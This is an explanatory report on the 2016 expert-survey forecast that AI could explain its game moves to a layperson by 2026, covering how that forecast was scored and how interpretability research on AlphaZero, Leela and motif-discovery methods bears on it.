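# The 2016 expert forecast that AI would explain its game moves to a layperson

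## What the survey asked, what the experts forecast and how it has been scored

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a questionnaire in which AI researchers forecast when machines will be able to do particular things. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that studies the future of AI, ran it in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Most of the 32 tasks in the first edition concern performance, such as folding laundry or winning at poker, but one is to explain to a layperson the moves of a machine that plays a computer game well. Game-playing programs of the time could beat strong human players, but they produced moves and numerical evaluations without giving reasons. Taken together, the researchers who considered this task gave it an even chance of becoming feasible within 10.2 years, or by the summer of 2026.

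### The question

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the 2016 survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, and they reported it in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS or ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine learning, and 352 (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The invitation left out the survey's content and goals to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. Respondents differed only slightly from a random sample of non-respondents in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. The respondents were therefore probably a fair sample of machine learning researchers, though few can have specialised in games or in explanation.

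Each respondent saw four of the 32 tasks, drawn at random. The Explain milestone read, in full: "For any computer game that can be played well by a machine ..." Respondents received no example and no indication of who should do the explaining.

The survey gave respondents a definition of "feasible", which AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reproduces in full. A task counts as feasible if at least one of the labs with the most resources "could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to, regardless of whether any lab would.

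This definition makes the forecast much easier to confirm than to refute. A working system shows that the task is feasible, but the lack of one does not prove that it is infeasible, since the big labs may have had no interest in the task. A working system may also appear up to a year after the task becomes feasible. If the task first became feasible in August 2026, the forecast would have been right even if no system existed until the summer of 2027.

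### The forecast

Thirty-eight people answered the question about the Explain milestone, each giving three pairs of a date and a probability. Grace and colleagues combined these answers into one forecast in three steps.

The researchers first fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. Its density is proportional to t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ), where t is the number of years from the survey, k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it along the time axis. The cumulative version, F(t), rises from zero towards 100%. For each person, they chose the k and θ that minimised the sum of (F(t) − p)² over the three answers, where p is the probability the person stated. They then averaged the 38 curves year by year. For this task, the average curve crosses 50% at 10.2 years. The paper calls this figure a "median", but it is the midpoint of the averaged curve, not the middle answer among the 38.

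Ten years and 73 days from the first day of the survey is 15 July 2026, and from the last day it is 9 September. Guesses from 38 people don't justify such an exact date, but "summer 2026" is a fair approximation. The forecast put the task in the middle of the tasks surveyed. It was close to the forecasts for writing a good high-school history essay (9.6 years) and composing a Top 40 song (11.4), and much shorter than those for matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition (33.8) or routinely proving publishable theorems (43.4).

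Behind the single number lie two different questions. Some respondents had to say in how many years the task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities framing). The others had to say how likely it was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing). Logically both questions ask for points on the same curve. The middle answers, as AI Impacts lists them, do not lie on the same curve at all:

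| Framing | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities | 10% within 5 years | 50% within 10 years | 90% within 15 years |
| Fixed-years | 30% within 10 years | 60% within 20 years | 90% within 50 years |

The fixed-years group therefore gave a 30% chance within ten years, while the other group gave 50%. A straight line between the fixed-years group's first two answers reaches 50% after nearly 17 years, in early 2033. The gap is wider at 90%, which the fixed-years group reached by 2066 and the other group by 2031.

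Some of this may be chance, since an even split would leave only 19 people in each group. But Grace and colleagues saw framing effects in all their questions about timing and in pilot studies. The effect varied by task. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the fixed-probabilities group's median answer for an even chance was exactly ten years. For that same ten-year date, the fixed-years group gave less than 50% for seven of these tasks (including the Explain milestone), exactly 50% for five and more than 50% for three. Since the forecasting literature offered no clear guidance on which framing is more accurate, Grace and colleagues averaged over both.

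The headline figure of 10.2 years is much closer to the fixed-probabilities answers than to the others. Averaging the two groups' median answers would give a 40% chance at ten years, whereas the headline figure implies about 50%. The results can differ because the published method averages each respondent's whole curve, and a few respondents who were confident of an early date can pull that average up. Someone who prefers the fixed-years framing could reasonably say that the experts thought the milestone was more likely than not to be still unmet in 2026.

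### What later surveys add

In late 2019 some of the same researchers ran a related survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). They questioned 296 researchers from the 2018 editions of the two conferences and, as a separate sample, 49 people whose new answers they could match to the ones those people gave in 2016. They also combined the answers differently, taking the median of each curve parameter, k and θ, instead of averaging the curves. A date from that survey is therefore not directly comparable with the 2016 survey's 10.2 years unless it comes with the sample it describes and a recalculation of the older data.

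The choice of sample matters. Forecast dates for several near-term milestones were earlier in the 2019 survey than in the 2016 one. But the 49 returning respondents moved their even-odds date for machines that outperform humans at every task from 2062 to 2076, a shift that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the gamma curve, which both surveys used, always rises to 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view that something may never happen.

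AI Impacts repeated its survey between 12 June and 3 August 2022, with 738 respondents. Their middle forecast for the Explain milestone was 2031, according to a table Scott Alexander compiled for *Through a Glass Darkly* in *Asterisk* magazine. This put the task nine years away, whereas the 2016 respondents had thought it ten years away.

The third survey, in October 2023, was much larger, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports around 250 estimates for each task. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, states that all but six of the 39 tasks had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The Explain milestone is not among the six exceptions, so its even-odds date was no later than 2033. The earlier preprint, by Grace, Stewart and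 colleagues (2024), found that this date had moved about 1.8 years earlier since the 2022 survey, but the confidence interval ran from 1.3 years later to 4.8 years earlier (p = 0.25), which is compatible with no change.

AI Impacts kept every old task on the list, including those that machines had arguably mastered, and respondents went on assigning them future dates. In Alexander's example, his judges agreed that a program called Pluribus had met the poker milestone in 2019, but the experts of 2022 expected it in 2027. The later forecasts therefore don't show that AI was still unable to explain its game moves to a layperson in 2022 or 2023.

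Grace and colleagues added one question relevant to the milestone to the 2023 survey. They asked 912 respondents how likely it was that users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning a correct account of its internal decision-making that humans can understand. Sixty-one per cent put the chance below 40%, and only a fifth put it above 50%. Researchers in 2023 thus expected AI to give explanations that feel complete to a layperson within a decade, but doubted that explanations would soon describe a system's decision-making accurately. The two questions differ in date and scope, but the contrast suggests that many researchers did not regard them as the same problem.

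### Two scorings from 2023

Two people publicly graded the 2016 forecasts in 2023, and both marked the Explain milestone as met. Alexander, working with three judges, dated it to 2022, four years ahead of the first survey's middle forecast. The judges credited five new milestones to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a few months after the 2022 survey closed. According to Alexander, the experts had predicted waits of five, four, five, ten and nine years for those milestones. The Explain milestone is the only task in his table with a nine-year wait, so it must be one of the five.

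The evidence behind this verdict was thin. Alexander had in mind Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, and a partial game of chess in which ChatGPT explained all its moves before it began making impossible ones. He supposed ChatGPT could also give a plausible reason for a chess engine's move.

The other scorer was Patrick Levermore, in Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. He first marked the task as not met, then changed his verdict on 3 March 2023, after Alexander had put those examples to him and his own tests of ChatGPT had narrowly persuaded him. ChatGPT explained its own Scrabble moves well. When he told it to imagine watching Agent57, an Atari-playing program, play Montezuma's Revenge, it clearly summarised what it imagined the program to be doing and why.

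The two verdicts are therefore not independent. Neither scorer seems to have asked laypeople whether explanations of a strong program's real moves felt concise and complete. In the chess and Scrabble games ChatGPT was explaining its own play, and in the Atari case there was no play to explain. Their "yes" was a reasonable guess about what language models could do, and it may well have been right, but it does not establish that machines have passed such a test.

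Levermore's numbers show how much can depend on such a guess. He used the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) over all the questions. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. He took "feasible" to mean that a lab had publicly achieved the task within a year of the forecast date. So in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, he scored the probabilities that applied five and a half years after it. The experts had given the Explain milestone 10% at five years and 50% at ten, and his method rounds down, so he used 10%.

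The experts' forecast was 10%, so marking the task as met gives them a squared error of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, compared with 0.01 for "not met". The difference raises their average over 32 tasks by 0.025. Recalculating from Levermore's table gives an average of 0.1875 with the milestone not met and 0.2125 with it met, matching the 0.19 and 0.21 that Rethink Priorities published before and after the correction. Levermore revised his verdict on the StarCraft task on the same day, but this didn't change the score because the forecast was 50%, which gives an error of 0.25 either way. The experts' score therefore worsened only because of the changed verdict on explaining game moves, which rested on a few exchanges with a chatbot.

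Under the same scoring at the ten-year date, only the fixed-years group's score depends on the outcome. Its 30% forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the milestone was met by the early summer of 2026, and 0.3² = 0.09 if it was not. The fixed-probabilities group's 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

A single outcome is weak evidence even for comparing the two groups. If someone initially thought the 30% and 50% forecasts equally likely to be right, learning that the milestone was met would move the odds only to 5 to 3 in favour of the 50% forecast. Learning that it was not met would move them only to 7 to 5 in favour of the 30% forecast.

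If the milestone did arrive by 2026, there is another reason to give the experts less credit for the date than its accuracy would suggest. The Explain milestone has the same middle forecast, ten years, as 14 other tasks. Six of those tasks share its full set of 5, 10 and 15 years, including assembling any LEGO set and reading a text aloud as well as a voice actor. Alexander suspects that many respondents were choosing a number that sounds right for a hard but not impossible problem, and would have chosen much the same number in any year. The move from ten years in 2016 to nine in 2022 fits that suspicion well.

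## How to turn the wording into a test

To judge whether machines have reached the Explain milestone, a tester must first decide what its single sentence requires. Explainability researchers, who study how to make AI decisions understandable to people, have faced many of the same choices when designing experiments. Their studies show what a tester can measure and how a test can mislead.

### "Any computer game that can be played well by a machine"

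Taken literally, "any" means every game that machines play well, and some other tasks in the survey support that reading. Grace and colleagues wrote "most types of text" in a translation task and "50% of Atari games" in another task, so they limited the scope when they wanted to. But they also used "any" for assembling LEGO sets and answering easily Googleable questions, and few people would call those tasks infeasible because a machine failed on one awkward set or one obscure question.

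The literal reading is also very demanding because machines keep learning new games. Some of these, such as StarCraft II, run in real time, so it is unclear what counts as a single move. A practical version would be "nearly every game, including games that the system's builders did not choose".

The sentence doesn't specify whether one system has to cover all the games or whether a lab may build a separate explainer for each. The survey's definition of "feasible" gives a lab up to a year of work, so some tailoring seems fair. Most published studies cover a single game. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed Motive Games* presents methods for Diplomacy, Risk and a three-player negotiation game, which is still far from covering "any" game.

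### "Explain the machine's choice of moves"

In the 2017 paper, the task is labeled "Explain Own Actions in Games", which suggests that the player must explain its own moves. The longer description that respondents answered doesn't include this requirement.

Researchers have built both kinds of system. QUEEN, the language model in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), plays chess and gives reasons for its own moves. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) describes a system meant to explain why a separate engine rates one move above another. A test could require self-explanation because an outside system can only infer the player's reasons. But a program that explains itself may also produce the move by one process and the text by another, so its explanation could still be inaccurate. It seems better to accept either kind of system and check whether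 the explanation is accurate.

The explanation has to come from a machine. In the chess-puzzle experiment in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), the researchers wrote the explanations themselves. That is a reasonable way to study readers, but it cannot show that a machine has reached the milestone.

### "Feels concise and complete"

The word "feels" makes the layperson's impression the standard. An explanation meets that standard if the layperson finds it short enough and has no obvious question left. But the system must also "explain the machine's choice", and a false story arguably doesn't do that, even if it is satisfying. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) cites the philosopher David Lewis, who held that explaining an event means giving some information about its causes. By that definition, an explanation of a move must include something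 that led the machine to choose it.

A rationale gives a plausible reason for a move, whether or not the machine chose it for that reason, while a faithful explanation gives what actually led to the choice. Suppose a chess engine moves a rook to an open file. "The rook now controls the file" is a rationale. It may be true of the position and still have played no part in the engine's decision, which might have depended on a line of play ten moves long, so factual accuracy is a weaker requirement than faithfulness.

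Some researchers have deliberately aimed for rationales. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, worked with Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played, turned their remarks into rules for generating sentences, and used the rules to train a translation network that converts a game state and an action into a sentence. They then showed 53 adults three robots making identical moves. One gave rationales, one only announced its actions and one displayed numbers. The robot that gave rationales was ranked first for satisfaction most often.

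In a larger follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues had 60 people play a version of Frogger that paused for ten seconds after every action while they said why they had taken it. The researchers trained a new network on the resulting pairs of actions and reasons, of which there were over 2,000. Another 128 people then watched five moves, each with three rationales: one from the network, one picked at random from the players' remarks and one that the researchers considered the best human answer. They rated each rationale on a five-point scale for four qualities, including whether it justified the action and whether it helped them understand it. The network's rationales scored well above the random ones and below the best human ones.

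The five moves, however, came from human players, so there was no machine decision for the rationales to describe. The study is good evidence that a simple network could produce rationales that satisfied lay readers in one game by 2019, but not that it could report a machine's reasons.

Ehsan and colleagues also compared two versions of the network, one given only the squares around the frog and one given the whole board. The first produced short, local rationales, and the second produced longer ones that mentioned plans. When asked which style gave them more confidence in the player, 48 people chose the longer one and 15 chose the shorter one.

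According to Weld and Bansal, a good explanation is both easy to understand and faithful, but these goals almost always compete. A full trace of a large neural network is too complex to follow, and any simplification leaves out part of the truth. The same applies to search, where any explanation has to summarise a huge tree of possible continuations. Weld and Bansal also cite psychological research in which people preferred an explanation with one cause to one with two, even when the two-cause explanation was more probable. A test based only on the listener's satisfaction may therefore reward the wrong explanation.

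*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that put faithfulness first. In a simple strategy game built for the study, a program repeatedly chose one of four targets to attack. The 124 participants, none of whom had studied computer science or taken an AI course, tried to predict its choice 14 times. After each prediction, one group saw only what the program did. The others also saw saliency maps, which highlighted the parts of the board that most affected the program's estimates, bars showing how many points of each type it expected, or both. These displays came directly from the program's network, without simplification.

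People who saw both displays described the program's strategy significantly better than those who saw neither. But at three of the 14 points, the group that saw both was the worst at predicting the program's choice, and the group that saw neither was the best. The group that saw both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. The displays were faithful, but few people would have called them concise.

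Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, tried to balance the two. Their system uses a diagram of causes and effects in a simplified StarCraft II, which shows, for example, that supply depots help the player destroy enemy units. A "complete" explanation follows the whole chain from an action to its rewards, while a "minimally complete" one keeps only the first and last links. The system can also answer "why not?" questions by comparing the chosen action with an alternative.

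The researchers divided 120 people evenly between four conditions and asked them to predict the program's next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one and a wrong answer earned none. The average score was 10.9 out of 16 with the causal explanations, 9.0 with simpler ones that only named relevant variables and 8.5 with no explanations. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned almost nothing useful. The causal explanations produced a real but modest gain.

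Madumal and colleagues also asked people whether the explanations seemed complete, which is very close to the milestone's wording. On a five-point scale, the causal version scored 0.87 higher than the simpler explanations (p = 0.012) and 0.71 higher than no explanation (p = 0.061, just short of significance). People's ratings of how well they understood the program did not differ significantly. Prediction and satisfaction are different measures, so a tester should record both.

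An explanation can help people predict an agent's behaviour better without their liking it more. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, gave 29 university students explanations of agents in a simulated search-and-rescue mission on a grid. In their method, a simple decision tree imitates the agent, and a language model turns the relevant branch into prose. A language model also wrote a second set of explanations from raw examples of the agent's behaviour. The odds of a correct prediction were 14 times higher with the tree-based explanations, yet the students showed no significant preference between the two kinds. In interviews, some said that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but that they liked it at least as much, because it could have been true of a different agent.

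Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect false statements in such explanations, but their evidence for this is weak. Students' odds of flagging an error were 1.6 times as high where one existed, but the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 0.3 to 10. The preference result still shows that readers' satisfaction does not prove an explanation is correct.

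A tester can check factual accuracy separately, and in chess can compare many claims with an engine's analysis, as *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) does. Faithfulness is harder to check. One way is to change the feature the explanation cites and see whether the machine changes its move. If the engine supposedly moved its rook to attack an undefended pawn, it should rate that move lower once the pawn is defended. A single result is only suggestive, since the change may affect the position in other ways.

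### "A layman"

The survey specifies an "expert listener" for judging synthetic speech, so the choice of "layman" here was probably deliberate. The word clearly excludes AI researchers and strong players, but it may include people who don't know the rules. Hardly anyone knows the rules of every game that machines play, and a layperson may know none of them. But an explanation that also had to teach the rules of chess could not be concise, so it seems fairer to teach readers the rules before testing them.

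Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, offer a good model. They recruited 68 people online for a three-day chess study, admitted only those who passed a short test on the rules, and removed eight who missed a day or won every game. Rationales based only on the terms that the engine Stockfish uses to score a position did not significantly improve people's play over practice without guidance. Rationales that added facts such as an available checkmate did, although the two kinds did not differ significantly from each other. The researchers had added checkmate because the scoring function had no term for it. A faithful explanation of the scoring function may therefore leave out what helps a beginner.

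Many studies recruit less carefully. Seventy-eight per cent of the "mere mortals" in the study by Anderson and colleagues had played strategy games for at least ten hours. The 38 participants in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) rated their familiarity with gaming at 8.1 out of 10 on average. Such people are laypeople in AI but not in games, and they may fill gaps in an explanation that would puzzle a beginner. Language models are no substitute for human readers either, because in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) they failed to predict how much people would learn from explanations.

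### "Feasible"

The survey's definition does not strictly require a public demonstration. Levermore demanded one anyway, and the argument for doing so is that nobody can check a claim about what a lab could have done.

How much this matters depends on how the rest of the forecast is read. If a small university team can satisfy lay readers in one game, a leading lab could probably do so in several. But the claim that a lab could do it within a year is speculation if nobody has found a way to extract faithful reasons from a strong player. A tester can therefore accept public results that fall short of a full test if they show a method that works, and should record "unknown" if no such results exist.

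### An invented test

Suppose a tester draws 12 games from a list of games that machines play well, then picks 30 moves from each. The AI explains each move, and five lay readers say whether the explanation feels concise and complete. That makes 1,800 ratings, and the tester decides in advance that 80% must be "yes" for the AI to pass. The results below are invented.

| Games | Ratings | "Yes" | Share |
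|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven games, each with the same result | 1,650 | 1,518 | 92% |
| The twelfth game | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| All twelve games | 1,800 | 1,548 | 86% |

The system passes comfortably if the test uses the average or "most games", but it fails if the test requires "any game". Averages can also hide failures in real results. Madumal and colleagues measured how well their causal model predicted a program's next action in six environments. The simplest version of the model averaged 74%, but its results ranged from 95% in StarCraft II to 57% in a task where a simulated robot learns to walk.

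One clear failure would refute the literal claim of "any game", but even a perfect result would only make it more plausible. If a system passed in all 12 randomly drawn games, it could still fail in up to 22% of the games on the list (at 95% confidence, since 0.78 to the twelfth power is about 0.05).

The choice of moves matters as much as the choice of games. Ehsan and colleagues used five moves, selected to cover every direction and region of the board, because their volunteers tired quickly when rating more. If the builders of a system choose the moves, they can avoid the difficult ones. Random selection prevents this but may fill the test with obvious moves. In the strategy game used by Anderson and colleagues, at least three-quarters of the people who saw no explanation correctly predicted four of the 14 choices. At other points the program did something counter-intuitive, and every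 group did worse than chance. The researchers warn that averaging such different situations "cancels out" the effects. A tester should therefore report surprising moves separately, since a layperson most needs an explanation for those.

It would also help to include placebo explanations, which look like reasons but contain no useful information. If readers call these complete too, their approval of the real ones means little.

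### Three readings

The remaining disagreement is mainly about how accurate and faithful the explanations must be and what range of games they must cover. Under every reading below, a second system may do the explaining, the explanations are for people who know the rules but are not skilled players, and public evidence short of a full test can be enough.

On the lenient reading, machines have reached the milestone if laypeople find the explanations concise and complete in familiar games such as chess. This reading takes "feels" literally and doesn't require "any" to mean every game.

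The middle reading adds that what the explanations say about the position and the consequences of the move must be true. It fits the ordinary meaning of "explain" better, because few people would accept an explanation after learning that the threat it described did not exist.

The strict reading, which gives the most weight to "any" and "the machine's choice," requires explanations that are also faithful, in any game that machines play well. The main argument against it is that when Grace and colleagues wanted to ask about a system's true reasons in 2023, they wrote a separate, explicit question.

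## Testing explanations drawn from analysis of AlphaZero and similar players

The most direct way to meet the strict reading would be to find a strong program's reasons for its moves inside the program. Researchers have tried this mainly with AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero (Leela). DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Leela is an open-source chess engine of the same design.

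### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and a prediction of the game's result. The search builds a tree of possible continuations and scores each new position with the network. It tries a move more often if the network gives that move a high probability or if the positions that follow score well. When the search ends, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

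Neither the network nor the search gives a reason in words. Each of the network's 20 main layers outputs 16,384 unlabelled numbers, and the search produces only counts of how often it tried each move and scores for the results. Baier and Kaisers (2020) point out in *Towards Explainable MCTS* that a decision made by such a search results from thousands of simulated futures and the relationships between them. The final count of tries is far shorter than a record of those simulations, but a layperson would learn nothing about chess from it.

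### Looking for human concepts in the network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues investigated whether the network's numbers correspond to ideas that chess players use. Their method, concept probing, starts with a human concept written as a formula that gives a value for any position. The formula for whether the player has both bishops gives 1 or 0, while the one for king safety gives a score. They took many concepts from Stockfish 8's scoring function and programmed another 116 themselves.

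They then ran positions from human games through the network, recorded the activity at one layer and fitted a simple model, the probe, to estimate the concept from that activity:

estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Each z is one of the layer's 16,384 numbers. The fitting procedure chooses weights w and a constant b that bring the estimates close to the true values, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. For yes-or-no concepts, a further step turns the sum into a probability. The researchers trained each probe on 50,000 to 100,000 positions and tested it on different ones. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing scores 0.

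The probe has to be simple, since a powerful one might compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the network. As a further check, McGrath and colleagues fitted probes to the raw board and to an untrained network. They repeated the procedure for every layer and for snapshots taken over a million training steps, to find where and when each concept became detectable.

According to the longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), probes trained to predict Stockfish's overall evaluation scored above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 training steps onwards. For many concepts, probes performed poorly until about 32,000 steps and then improved rapidly. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, compared games between snapshots of AlphaZero before he saw the probing results. He judged that it understood piece values well by 32,000 steps and that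 its handling of king safety improved afterwards, which fits the order the researchers found in the network's evaluations.

But a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have detected something merely correlated with it. Even if the network does encode the concept, it may have little influence on the output. For example, probes could read a Stockfish term called "imbalance" from early layers but not from the last one, and the term added almost nothing to predictions of the network's evaluation. The study also left out the search, so the move the network ranks highest may not be the one AlphaZero plays. Reading king safety from the network is therefore not enough to establish that AlphaZero played a particular move to protect its king.

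### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Human concepts may also be the wrong place to look if AlphaZero's best moves depend on ideas that people don't have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, therefore started from the program's choices, including its search. They compared the line of play that the search preferred with a worse line from the same tree, and looked for a list of weights v that satisfies

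v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same point in the worse line. Among the lists that satisfy the inequality, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, which keeps most entries at zero. The result is a candidate concept, something the preferred plan has more of. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

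To find concepts that could be taught, the researchers took an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions typical of the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and checked whether it improved on the others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest, keeping only concepts that could be reconstructed better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games.

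The human learners were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
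| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that mix of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3. All four received the teaching, so there is no comparison with practice alone. The researchers also acknowledge that the first round may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves.

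A bigger problem for the Explain milestone is that the method doesn't produce explanations in words. The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, without a name or description of the concept, and had to find the common idea themselves. Laypeople lack that skill, and even the grandmasters called some of the positions "very complicated".

The researchers wrote explanations of a few puzzles themselves. In one, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. That weakness later let White give up the queen and still have the better position. A layperson who knows the rules could probably follow this explanation, so people can put some of AlphaZero's unusual moves into plain words.

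### Look-ahead inside Leela

Work on Leela has come closer to showing what causes a move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela's network with the search switched off. In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn takes it and White's rook delivers checkmate. The researchers wanted to know whether the network's choice of the knight move depends on the later rook move.

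Researchers ran a chess network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copied the activity for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If the network's preferred move changes, that square held information the choice depended on. Across 22,500 puzzles, the square where the player's following move would land had an unusually strong effect. Changing its activity in one layer reduced the odds of the correct move by enough to take a 50% probability down to 13%. A probe could also read that future move from the network with 92% accuracy.

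A faithful explanation needs this kind of causal evidence, but a layperson could do little with a list of changes in probability after edits to a network. The researchers also took the winning line from a puzzle database and kept only puzzles that Leela solved. They were therefore confirming that a known line influenced the choice, which is easier than discovering an unknown reason for a puzzling move.

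Later work makes a simple summary harder. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network looks ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, and evidence that it also processes alternative lines. But the effects varied greatly with the type of position. One component mattered a lot when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and less in other positions.

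An explanation based only on the network's look-ahead may describe a real computation and still give the wrong reason for its choice. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines 8,648 puzzles in which the network favoured the correct move in a middle layer but not in its final output. Signs of look-ahead remained, but the last layers shifted towards safer moves. When the network's activity was pushed away from safety, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The full engine found the winning moves with enough search, so even a correct account of the network may not explain the move that Leela plays.

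Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, get closest to explaining a single decision. They break the network's activity into simpler features, suppress these one at a time and record the effects on later features and on the move. In one position White can give checkmate with the queen, but the network gives that move a probability of only 29%, against 36% for a pawn capture. The researchers trace the low probability to an overestimate of the defensive role of one pawn. "It gave too much weight to defending with that pawn" might satisfy a layperson, but it is a loose human translation of a diagram of numbered features. Three chess players rated how consistent individual features were, but not explanations of moves.

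### Motifs written as code

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, by Ori Press and Alexander Golubev of Nebius AI, presents BinProp, a method that doesn't examine the engine's internals. A language model proposes chess ideas, or motifs, as short computer programs that return "true" or "false" for a position. BinProp tests each motif on 200,000 positions that Stockfish has scored, half of them winning and half losing for the player to move. "Ahead in material", for example, is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. BinProp keeps a motif if these two figures differ by more than one percentage point and the motif doesn't overlap too much with a better one. The language model receives the results and proposes more motifs, for 100 rounds.

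To explain a move, BinProp has Stockfish play on from that move and from a weaker alternative. It then selects up to three motifs that tend to be true after the better move and false after the worse one. A script records the facts behind each motif, such as which squares near the king a bishop attacks, and a language model turns them into readable sentences. Another script checks piece locations and material counts against the board.

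Press and Golubev tested the motifs on 100 positions from master games. They measured how accurately each motif classified unseen positions from three groups: some that kept the advantage, some that followed the weaker move, and some in which the player started well but then lost the advantage. A motif's score was the lowest of its three accuracies, which penalised motifs that relied on accidental differences, such as a pawn on a particular square. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as the language model, BinProp averaged 29.6%, compared with 3.1% when the model proposed motifs directly.

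That is a large improvement, but the score is still low. Guessing at random for each position would average about 35% on the same measure. BinProp's motifs are meaningful, but they often fail to separate good continuations from bad ones.

The human evidence is also thin. In blind comparisons, fifteen titled chess masters chose whether BinProp's explanation or a directly prompted one better explained why a position favoured one side. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so there may be no real preference. No laypeople took part, and nobody was asked whether an explanation felt complete.

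The method carries over to other games. Press and Golubev ran the same discovery procedure on Go, and scores rose for all eight language models they tried. The best average was 31.4%, up from 15.9% with direct prompting. They also applied it to draughts and shogi. The chess motifs don't transfer, so BinProp has to write a new set for each game, which requires a strong engine and a large collection of positions. These requirements seem reasonable for a lab with a year to work on it, but results from four board games are little evidence that the method would work for real-time video games.

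### What this work counts for

This research does not show that machines have reached the milestone on the lenient reading, because none of these studies asked laypeople whether an explanation felt concise and complete. Most did not produce explanations for a listener. BinProp did, but how laypeople would judge them is unknown.

BinProp also comes closest to meeting the middle reading, since it checks basic facts about the board. But a true statement about a bishop may have little to do with why the move is good, and the low scores suggest this happens often. The strict reading is further from being met. The Leela studies provide faithful evidence, but they cover only one game and mostly leave out the search. Press and Golubev say that their test does not measure whether motifs reproduce the engine's reasoning.

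A defender of this work could reply that it supplies the raw material for lay explanations, and that a lab could do the rest. The first claim has good support. AlphaZero was trained without human games, yet its network contains information that matches many human concepts, and the Leela experiments offer ways to check which information affects a move. The search can also supply material. Baier and Kaisers built a preliminary system for Connect Four and another board game, Breakthrough, that fills sentence templates with statistics from the search tree. It can produce sentences such as "The best choice for the opponent seems to be e2" and compare how likely each player is to win after different moves. They suggest beginners as one possible audience.

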